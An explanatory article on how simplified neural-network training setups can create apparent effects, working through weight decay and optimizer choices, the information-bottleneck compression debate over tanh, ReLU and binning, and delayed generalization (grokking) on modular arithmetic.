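# Artifacts that simplified training setups create rather than reveal

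## What a simplified training setup is and what counts as an artifact

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does some task well. The networks behind commercial chatbots have billions of weights, and few researchers can afford to experiment at that size. Those who want to know how learning works therefore usually build a simplified setup, or toy setup, which is a training experiment made deliberately small or clean so that they can run it often and understand it fully.

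Much of what researchers believe about learning comes from simplified training setups. Some of these findings hold for networks in general, but others hold only because of a choice in the setup, and they are artifacts when researchers present them as general facts. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what goes into a training run.

### How training works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a learning system into an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture fixes how the network computes an output from an input and its weights $\theta$. The data are examples, such as labelled images or stretches of text. The task takes the form of a loss $L(\theta)$, a single number that is large when the outputs are bad. The learning rule changes the weights to bring the loss down, and in its plainest form it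 reads

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Subtracting a multiple of the gradient moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far they move. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small, but if it is too large the weights overshoot and the loss can rise.

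When the task is to pick one of several classes, the network first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. (For a language model the classes are the tokens, words or pieces of words, that could come next.) The softmax function turns the logits $y_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ for the correct class, averaged over the examples. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41 if that class is correct. Raising its logit to 10 reduces the loss to about 0.0002. In exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its logits larger.

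Computers do arithmetic with limited precision. The common format float32 keeps about 7 significant decimal digits, and float64 keeps about 16. In float32, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives 1.

Full-batch training computes each update from the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random subset, called a mini-batch, which takes less computation per update and gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Much language-model pretraining is single-pass, meaning the model sees each example about once. Its mini-batches are still large. In the main runs of *Delta-Matching* (2026), a study of training with 8-bit numbers, each update used 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, a little over a million tokens in total, and a run took 28,610 updates.

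A training program picks the initial weights at random, and usually the order of the data too. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same seed should give the same run, and a different seed should give a somewhat different one. The size of the difference depends on what the seed controls. In *Delta-Matching*, changing the seed changes the initial weights but not the data order.

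Most recipes also include weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each update. The usual software multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay setting, before adding the gradient step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives 0.1 as the standard default for $\lambda$. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the pretraining of a language model on 400 billion tokens, lists that value and a peak learning rate of 0.00045. At that peak, decay alone would take about 22,000 updates to shrink a weight to 37% of its size, compared with 1,000 in a toy run with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$.

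Even the meaning of the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ varies. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the inventors of the now standard form of weight decay recommended keeping it independent of the learning rate, but the default code in two popular libraries multiplies the two together. The paper's own experiments used $\lambda = 0.0001$ under the independent convention and $\lambda = 0.1$ under the other. If a paper reports $\lambda$ without the convention, readers could misjudge the strength of the weight decay by a factor of about a thousand.

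Plain SGD applies one learning rate to every weight. The optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed adapts the step to each weight separately. It keeps two running averages per weight. The first is an average of the gradient $g_t$:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}.$$

The second is an average of the squared gradient:

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}.$$

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this and then takes its step:

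$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Kingma and Ba suggest $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which guards against division by zero. On the first update the corrected averages are $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so nearly every weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$, however steep or shallow the loss is. Later steps also stay roughly within $\eta$, and multiplying all the gradients by a constant changes almost nothing. Setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$ averages over roughly the last 10 gradients, and setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$ averages over roughly the last 1,000 squared gradients. Language-model recipes often use $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which shortens the second average to about 20 updates. AdamW is Adam with the weight decay applied directly to the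 weights.

Everything that the researcher fixes before training starts, from $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to the batch size and the two $\beta$ values, is a hyperparameter.

### Why researchers simplify

The most obvious reason to simplify a training setup is money. Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 language models from scratch for *Physics of Language Models* and estimates that one run with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 100,000 US dollars. At that price, even this unusually large study varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. Its small synthetic experiments, on models with fewer than 100 million weights, cost 100 to 1,000 times less per run.

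Small networks are also easier to understand. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that the networks turn addition into rotation around a circle, and they worked out the whole algorithm, which nobody has done for a full-size language model.

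Simplification can also make exact theory possible. If a network has no nonlinear steps, its initial weights are chosen to suit the task and the learning rate goes to zero, the equations of training can separate into pieces that have exact solutions. Simon and colleagues defend such cases as sources of intuition, like the hydrogen atom in physics. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) add a social reason in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, which is that a newcomer with a textbook and a modest computer can reproduce a minimal experiment.

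| Simplification | What it stands in for | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| A network with thousands or a few million weights | Billions of weights | Many runs on one machine |
| A synthetic task with a known rule | Text or images from the web | A known right answer to look for inside the network |
| A small fixed dataset, repeated for many epochs | One pass over a huge dataset | Low cost, and a clean split between training and test examples |
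| Full-batch updates | Mini-batches | No sampling noise, so the run stays close to the equations |
| Strong weight decay | A setting near 0.1 | Slow effects arrive before the budget runs out |
| Linear layers or special initial weights | A standard architecture and random weights | Exact solutions |
| Hand-chosen hyperparameters and few seeds | A search over settings | Time |

Small experiments can still be reliable, and in one case they predicted the results of longer training better than mid-sized runs did. Allen-Zhu tested a lightweight architectural addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. The small synthetic experiments showed a benefit. In mid-sized runs on real text (1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens), noise mostly hid the benefit, but it reappeared in every matched comparison at one to two trillion tokens.

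*Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes toy models as inventions that strip away irrelevant details. The researcher has to decide which details are irrelevant before running the experiment, and is sometimes wrong.

### What makes an effect an artifact

In experimental science, an artifact is roughly a result that comes from the experimental arrangement and not from the phenomenon under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999) gives a definition along these lines. This definition is not quite enough for neural networks, because every training effect comes from an arrangement that includes at least a learning rate and a dataset. A more useful definition is that an artifact is an effect that depends on a choice left out of the claim about that effect.

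WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* describes a similar definition by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. In their definition, something interferes with the causal chain between the thing under study and the data, and whether the result counts as an artifact depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. An anatomist has to disregard the sparkles because the kidney doesn't contain any, while a doctor uses them to find the stone.

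Training experiments go wrong in this way for four rather different reasons.

An error in measurement or arithmetic can produce the effect by itself. For example, if the probability of the correct class is within a billionth of 1, float32 rounds it to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, which a paper might report as a perfect fit. Recomputing the loss in float64 gives a small positive value instead.

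The task may also have a feature that nobody intended. For example, a program that generates multiple-choice sorting exercises might always list the right answer first, so that a network scores 100% by picking the first option. The score would be accurate, but the network would not have learned to sort.

A real effect may also be conditional, meaning that it appears only in a certain range of settings. Teams training large transformers had reported failures that did not appear in small models with the same hyperparameters. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate, two of these failures appeared in small models too, and remedies from the large runs also worked on them. The claim that small transformers do not fail in these ways therefore held at ordinary learning rates but not in general, which shows that the absence of an effect can also be an artifact.

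Lastly, the effect may be a result of selection. A researcher might train twenty networks, see a sudden jump in two of them and publish one of those two curves. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn that a large enough search over hyperparameters is almost certain to turn up false positives. This can happen without dishonesty, through a series of reasonable decisions that could have gone otherwise, which statisticians call forking paths.

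### A verdict on the claim

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, argues that an artifact results when a researcher draws an unsound inference from data, so the fault lies in the conclusion rather than the observation. One of Feest's examples is the mesosome, which biochemists for some years took to be a newly found component of bacterial cells. The structure they saw under the microscope was real, but preparing the samples had created it, and they were wrong to conclude that living bacteria contain it.

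An experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows the same thing for networks. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a smaller one, with its output multiplied by a constant. When the constant is 0.1, the hidden weights grow and line up with the smaller network's features. When it is 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. This second result supports the narrow claim that a network with a large output multiplier can fit its data while its hidden weights stay almost where they started, but the same result refutes the broad claim that a network whose loss is falling must be learning new features.

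The wording of papers makes the broad reading likely. "Networks learn simple patterns first" is a generic statement, and Wilson (2020) notes in *Constraints on generality* that generics don't mention the conditions under which they hold. The psychology paper *Constraints on Generality (COG)* argues that when authors don't state limits, readers are left to assume the widest possible generalization. It proposes that authors state in every empirical article how far its findings apply.

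Stating a claim's limits can make it correct, but sometimes also uninteresting. In a deliberately silly example from Jeffares and van der Schaar, curves modelled on the literature show the number of primes among a network's rounded weights tracking its test performance. The relationship holds for those curves but is useless. They have a similar concern about serious work on effects that rarely occur in practice, such as grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. So a claim about a conditional effect must name the conditions, and there must be a reason to care about them.

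### Changing one setting

Suppose a researcher trains a small network on 500 fixed examples, with full-batch AdamW, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$. Around update 3,000 the test accuracy drops from 80% to 65%, and then it climbs to 95%. The researcher writes that networks lose a first, crude solution before they find a good one. (The experiment and its numbers are invented.)

The general claim mentions no setting, but weight decay is an obvious possible cause of the dip because it erodes whatever the network has learned. To test this, the researcher sets $\lambda$ to 0 and keeps everything else the same, including the seeds, so that each new run starts from the same weights as its partner. If the dip appears in all ten runs with weight decay and in none without it, the general claim is false, and the dip depends on weight decay. If the dip also appears without weight decay, it could still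 depend on another setting.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, decay works ten times more slowly, so a dip that came at update 3,000 might now come around update 30,000. A run that stops at update 10,000 could miss it, and the researcher may conclude that only strong weight decay produces a dip. The researcher extends the runs to 100,000 updates and finds the dip around update 30,000 in nine seeds out of ten. These results support a narrower but more informative claim than the original, which is that on this task, weight decay causes a temporary loss of test accuracy and weaker decay delays it.

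The claim still applies only to training on 500 examples, because hyperparameters interact. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best weight decay rose as the model repeated its data more often, and reached 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights. Changing one setting shows its effect only at the current values of the others. With 500,000 examples instead of 500, the dip might appear without any weight decay, or not appear at all. The researcher would have to run that experiment to find out.

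## The compression phase that came from the activation function

In 2017 two researchers reported that neural networks first fit their training data and then, in a much longer second phase, their hidden layers lose information about the inputs. A year later another group changed only the activation function, and the second phase disappeared. Each unit in a network applies this function to the weighted sum of its inputs before passing the result on. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the new ones used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers as they are.

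### Mutual information and the information plane

The entropy of a variable measures in bits how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

If $X$ is one of 4,096 equally likely inputs, its entropy is 12 bits, because 12 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. The mutual information between $X$ and another variable $T$ is the part of this uncertainty that goes away once $T$ is known:

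$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T).$$

For example, if $T$ only records whether the input is in the first or second half of a list, 11 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 1 bit.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated all the units of a hidden layer as one variable $T$. They plotted the layer's information about the input $X$, written $I(X;T)$, on the horizontal axis and its information about the correct label $Y$, written $I(T;Y)$, on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point in this information plane, and the point moves during training. The plot comes from information bottleneck theory, in which a good representation keeps what is needed to predict the label and drops the rest of the input. Formally, it minimizes $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, where $\beta$ sets how much input information is worth keeping for each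 bit about the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks to sort the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2 and all used tanh. Training used SGD without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. They repeated it 50 times, each time with new initial weights and a new random sample of the patterns, typically 85% of them.

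The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the noise in SGD. Once the training error is small, the gradient's variation between mini-batches is larger than its average size, so the weights drift almost at random. They argued that this drift erases unneeded detail about the input, and they believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. They wrote that larger problems should be checked, but thought the two phases were probably a general property of training with SGD.

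### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues started from the original code and reproduced both phases in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of their 2018 conference paper. When they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase.

The result also held for larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, although the calculation needed so much computing that this test was limited to a single training run. Two more activation functions fitted the same pattern. Networks with softsign, which flattens at both ends like tanh but more gradually, showed modest compression, while networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, showed none.

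The measurement has a problem because the mutual information between inputs and activations cannot fall in these networks. The networks are deterministic, so an input always produces the same activations. If inputs and activations are continuous, an exact activation can identify the input to unlimited precision, and the mutual information is infinite. If there are only 4,096 inputs, the mutual information is finite, but tanh almost certainly gives each input its own activation pattern, so the value is 12 bits before, during and after training.

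To get a number that changes, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins of equal width and recorded only the bin of each activation. The input fully determines the bin, so their mutual information equals the bin's entropy. A unit carries $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits if it uses all 30 bins equally often, and 1 bit if it uses only two bins equally often.

A tanh unit moves toward the second case when its weights grow. Saxe and colleagues worked this out for a single unit, $h = \tanh(wx)$, whose input $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two end bins begin at ±0.933, and $h$ lands in one of them whenever $wx$ is above 1.68 or below −1.68. Their formula gives these values:

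| Weight $w$ | Inputs that land in the two end bins | Information in the bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits |

At the smallest weight, almost all activations are in the two bins next to zero. As the weight grows, they spread over all the bins and then pile up at the ends, where tanh is almost flat (the unit is saturated). The information therefore rises and then falls, even though the exact activation identifies $x$ at every weight in the table. A ReLU unit behaves differently because its output has no upper limit. Half of its activations land in the bin that contains zero, but the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising.

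This is hard to avoid in networks that start with small weights. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights can compute only a roughly linear function. Its weights have to grow before it can solve a task that requires a more nonlinear one. The effect is largest in narrow layers, because three fully saturated units can carry at most 3 of the 12 bits.

The compression phase in the original plots depended on equally wide bins as well as tanh units. Saxe and colleagues repeated the tanh experiment with bins spaced evenly along the input to tanh, which makes them much narrower near outputs of −1 and 1. Most layers no longer showed compression. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers, and only the smallest layers near the output lost any, close to the end of training.

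### Mini-batch noise and generalization

Saxe and colleagues also tested the claim that SGD noise causes compression by using full-batch training, which has no such noise. Tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with SGD, and ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The shift from steady to noisy gradients did occur in the ReLU networks, but no compression followed.

Compression also failed to predict generalization. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the patterns compressed strongly but still overfitted. In linear networks, the mutual information has an exact formula if one assumes a fixed amount of added noise. These networks never compressed, though some generalized well and others did not.

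A small example suggests why the link between compression and generalization is weak. In a network that computes $w_2 w_1 x$, halving $w_1$ and doubling $w_2$ leaves every output the same, so generalization cannot change. But it also halves the hidden value $w_1 x$, which changes the amount of information measured using bins or noise of a fixed size.

The results supported part of the original intuition. When 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, a linear network's information about those 70 rose at first and then fell. But the fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, and its total information about the input kept growing.

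### The argument over estimators

During the public review of the conference paper, the original authors accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. The critics tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU, but a later group found it in the disputed network using its own estimator.

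A reasonable objection to the ReLU measurement was that Saxe and colleagues had set the range of the bins by the largest activation anywhere in the network during training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations of different layers and epochs can differ by a factor of 100. A layer with small activations may then sit entirely in the lowest bin, where the estimator cannot detect any change. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bin edges for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values.

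With these bins, ReLU networks behaved differently depending on their initial weights. Some compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved. The single ReLU curve in the earlier work didn't show this variation. Averaged over 50 initializations, the ups and downs mostly cancelled. But three activation functions that do not saturate at both ends (ELU, Swish and centered softplus) showed compression on average, so measured compression doesn't require saturation at both ends.

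But adaptive bins are not simply more accurate than fixed bins. A more accurate estimate of the information in a deterministic network would be closer to infinity or to a constant, and neither has a compression phase. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore asked what the binned number measures. They built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden unit during training and use, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. In their MNIST test, moderate noise left the number of errors at about 50, the same as without noise.

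In such a network, two inputs are hard to tell apart if their activations are closer together than the noise. Training often pulls the activations of same-class inputs together, which lowers the mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in ordinary deterministic networks and showed that the binned estimate tracks it. The old plots therefore recorded a real geometric change in the networks, which was wrongly called a "loss of information". Saturation can cause this clustering by pushing activations into the corners of the available space.

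Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations could take at most 256 values each. The bins were then part of the network, so the mutual information could be computed exactly. On the original task, with 50 repetitions, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. Among the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU.

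They concluded that the original results were not artifacts of binning. That is right for the output layer and the last hidden layer, but the other hidden layers in their tanh network stayed almost constant, whereas an ordinary tanh network analyzed with 30 bins had shown both phases in every layer.

They also found small compression phases in a ReLU network trained on MNIST with a two-unit bottleneck layer. This network reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks passed 95%, but their hidden layers kept nearly all the information throughout training, so the information plane showed almost no change.

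### Compression with weight decay

Several later results suggest that weight decay, which the 2017 networks did not use, can lead to compression. Chelombiev and colleagues found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights and is closely related to weight decay, made ReLU networks compress late in training. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes ReLU networks that compressed on MNIST with weight decay but not without it.

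Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, offer a mechanism. They also add a small amount of noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, to the last hidden layer, whose noisy activations they call $Z$. Let $V$ be the average variance among activations of the same class, after rescaling the layer to a standard size. They prove that

$$I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}.$$

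The left side is the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. If the activations of each class shrink toward a single point, $V$ goes to zero and this information must too. The bound still depends on the assumed noise, since halving $\sigma$ quadruples it.

The theory also explains why compression can come late. Fitting the training data takes a number of updates proportional to $1/\eta$, while the shrinking takes a number proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the shrinking takes roughly 100 times as many updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires special assumptions about the network's shape and initial weights, but the experiments also covered networks outside those assumptions. In ReLU networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, stronger weight decay made the networks lose irrelevant information earlier. These networks started with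 weights eight times the usual size, a choice borrowed from work on grokking. A standard image network with ordinary initial weights and 50,000 training images also showed late compression, so large initial weights are not essential.

Mutual information remains hard to estimate in networks of this size. Some of Sakamoto and Sato's estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value. However, a second measure of dependence showed the same downward trend.

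Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by training 375 networks whose measured hidden units output only 0 or 1. The estimate still needs enough data. With 10,000 test images, it is reliable for layers of up to about ten units. In wider layers, nearly every image produces its own pattern of outputs, so the estimate stays at about $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. Nothnagel and Geiger consider many earlier information-plane results unreliable for reasons like these.

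Compression was common within the reliable range. In a large majority of their experiments, the information ended at least 25% below its peak, and weight decay could make the drop larger. But in the examples they plotted, the peak came at the first epoch, without the initial rise that binned tanh networks show. They suggest that the rise in ordinary networks comes from small initial weights, which place all activations in a few bins, as in the first row of the table above. If so, binning helped create the initial rise in the original curve as well as the later fall.

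Late compression can therefore occur without tanh, and weight decay encourages it, but the amount measured still depends on the noise or the bins. The claim about generalization has less support. Chelombiev and colleagues found that accuracy was related only to compression in the output layer, and in the binary networks of Nothnagel and Geiger the relationship changed with the task, the architecture and the regularization.

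## Delayed generalization on modular arithmetic

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported that small transformers can generalize long after they memorize their training data, and named this effect grokking. Later experiments showed that the amount of data, the weight decay, the size of the initial weights and the encoding of the inputs can each lengthen the delay or remove it.

### The original experiment

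Power and colleagues trained transformers to fill in gaps in tables of operations such as addition and division. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The best-known run used division, where $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. (Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which wraps around to 3.) The full table has 9,312 entries. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on a random half of the entries and tested it on the other half. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't indicate which numbers are close together.

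Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 updates, and it approached 100% only near a million updates, or roughly 110,000 epochs.

According to the appendix, most of the paper's experiments used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped at 100,000 updates. For the famous curve, Power and colleagues removed weight decay and allowed a million updates, "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". They also wrote that such delays were typical near the smallest dataset that allowed any generalization. On larger datasets, the training and test curves stayed closer together.

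The experiment supports the claim that a network can find a general solution after it has memorized its training data. Nanda and colleagues later observed this in a network learning addition modulo 113. They deleted the general solution from the network's output at different points in training and measured how much the training loss rose. The network had memorized its examples by epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs, its training loss depended increasingly on the general solution, although the test loss stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorized solution, and test accuracy jumped.

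A much broader claim is that a long delay is a normal feature of training. This can be true only if the delay persists under ordinary changes to the setup.

### How much of the table the network sees

Near the smallest workable dataset, the delay grows sharply as data is removed. Power and colleagues trained a network on 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, and found that removing another 1% of the table raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

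Nanda and colleagues used full-batch AdamW with weight decay $\lambda = 1$ and trained on 30% of the addition table, about 3,800 pairs. Their networks generalized after around 10,000 epochs. With 10% or 20% of the table they did not generalize within 40,000 epochs, and with 60% or more they generalized immediately. When the modulus was 401, 30% of the table was about 48,000 pairs, and the delay disappeared at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8. Networks trained on 5% or 10% of this larger table only memorized, while those trained on 20% generalized immediately. If grokking occurs at this modulus with $\lambda = 1$, it must occur when the training set is between 10% and 20% of the table.

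*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a reason for the threshold. Weight decay favours whichever solution produces larger logits from smaller weights. Memorizing requires larger weights as the dataset grows, but a general algorithm does not. Above some critical dataset size, the general algorithm can therefore produce the same logits with smaller weights. Just above that size its advantage is small, which would explain why the switch is slow there.

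Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found the expected peak. Their transformer, also learning addition modulo 113, needed about 3,500 steps to generalize at the critical size. With more data it needed only about 500, roughly as many as it needed to memorize the training pairs. It generalized from 2,000 pairs, whereas the networks of Nanda and colleagues had failed with about 2,550 pairs from the same table, so the critical size depends on more than the task.

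*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* contains similar evidence. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of about 70%. Other networks first learned the task perfectly from the full dataset and then continued training on a small part of it. They forgot some of the general solution, but their test accuracy fell to the same 70% only when that part was cut to 800–1,000 examples. If dataset size alone decided the outcome, the two dataset sizes would match. The paper concludes that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training also affect which solution a network finds.

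Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, mapped the outcomes across hyperparameters and found four regions, which they called phases. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same four names with explicit criteria:

| Phase | Final training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Test accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
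| Comprehension | At least 95% | At least 95% | At least 50% |
| Grokking | At least 95% | At least 95% | Below 50% |
| Memorization | At least 95% | Below 95% | Any |
| Confusion | Below 95% | Below 95% | Does not apply |

The 2026 paper applied these criteria to models trained to compute $x^y$ modulo $m$ across a grid of learning rates and weight decays. As $m$ rose from 97 to 1,997, memorization disappeared from the grid and comprehension became common. Grokking appeared mainly at intermediate values of $m$.

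Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, repeated runs with different seeds and counted how many generalized. The model was a transformer with only 11,856 weights, and a run succeeded if its accuracy on held-out examples reached 70% at any point. The tasks took four digits as input, so there were 10,000 possible examples. These are the numbers of successful runs at different levels of coverage, which is the share of the examples used for training:

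| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(ab + cd)$ mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $(ab + cd)$ mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $(ab + cd)$ mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| $(a+b)(c+d)$ mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Each cell has only three to five runs. When Ootani repeated the two modulo-10 tasks with ten runs each at 20% coverage, four runs succeeded on one task and three on the other, so the apparent difference between them at that level was mostly noise. The effect of coverage is much larger. The model failed at $(ab + cd)$ mod 10 in all ten runs at about 8% coverage but succeeded in every run at 40%, so the failures don't reflect a limit on what such a small network can compute.

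The threshold tended to rise with the number of possible answers, but there were exceptions. On a smaller three-digit task with 30% coverage, all ten runs succeeded modulo 6 and none did modulo 5. Ootani attributes this to 5 dividing the ten-digit input range evenly.

### Weight decay

The famous run by Power and colleagues, which trained on 50% of the table, generalized without weight decay, but the networks of Nanda and colleagues, which trained on 30%, never did. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) confirmed that networks can grok without weight decay if the dataset is large enough, and they traced the failures on smaller datasets to floating-point rounding in the softmax. Weight decay still reduces the amount of data needed. In the permutation task of Power and colleagues, it more than halved that amount compared with most of the alternatives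 they tried.

Its strength also sets the length of the delay. A simple estimate by Zhu and colleagues starts from a network that has already fitted its training data, so that the gradient is close to zero and only weight decay still acts. The overall size of the weights then shrinks from $w_0$ as $w(t) \approx w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is the decay rate. If the general solution has size $w^*$, the network reaches it after

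$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0 / w^*)}{\gamma}.$$

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay.

The appendix of Nanda and colleagues has epoch counts that could test this, but the first and last are probably swapped. The sentence that gives them states that weaker decay slows grokking, yet it lists about 3,000 epochs for $\lambda = 0.3$, 5,000–10,000 for $\lambda = 1$ and 20,000 for $\lambda = 3$. The main text and the caption of the accompanying figure also state that weaker decay slows grokking. The estimate above supports the swap too, because it implies that $\lambda$ times the number of epochs should stay roughly constant. With the counts swapped, the products are 6,000, 5,000–10,000 and 9,000, whereas as printed they range from 900 to 60,000.

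Strong enough weight decay can remove the delay. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks, nine for each combination of settings, to tell whether the first three digits in a string of thirty ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. With too little decay the networks only memorized, and with more they memorized first and generalized later. With still more, training and test loss fell together. The strongest decay stopped the networks from learning anything. Pearce and colleagues call grokking "a contingent phenomenon" because it depends on settings like these.

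The type of penalty matters too. Pearce and colleagues' networks grokked with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with an L1 penalty on modular addition, but they did see it with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Ootani varied weight decay on addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible examples in the training set:

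| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |

The paper reports ten runs per setting, but ten runs cannot produce a success rate of 27%. That figure matches another experiment in the paper, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded on the same task with the same decay. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because the rise to 90% and the fall to zero are so large.

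Power et al. and Nanda et al. both used a weight decay of 1 as their standard setting, but in Ootani's setup it prevented all learning. This may be partly because Ootani's learning rate was three times theirs, so the same $\lambda$ shrank the weights three times as much at each update.

These success rates also don't measure the original delay, because Ootani's definition of success doesn't require one. In the runs shown in the paper, training accuracy was only briefly ahead of held-out accuracy, so the sweep shows when a small network generalizes but provides little evidence about how long generalization is delayed. By contrast, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, count a run as grokking only if test accuracy passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. One of their training methods had delays of 520 to 610 epochs, so a slightly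 stricter cutoff would have excluded it.

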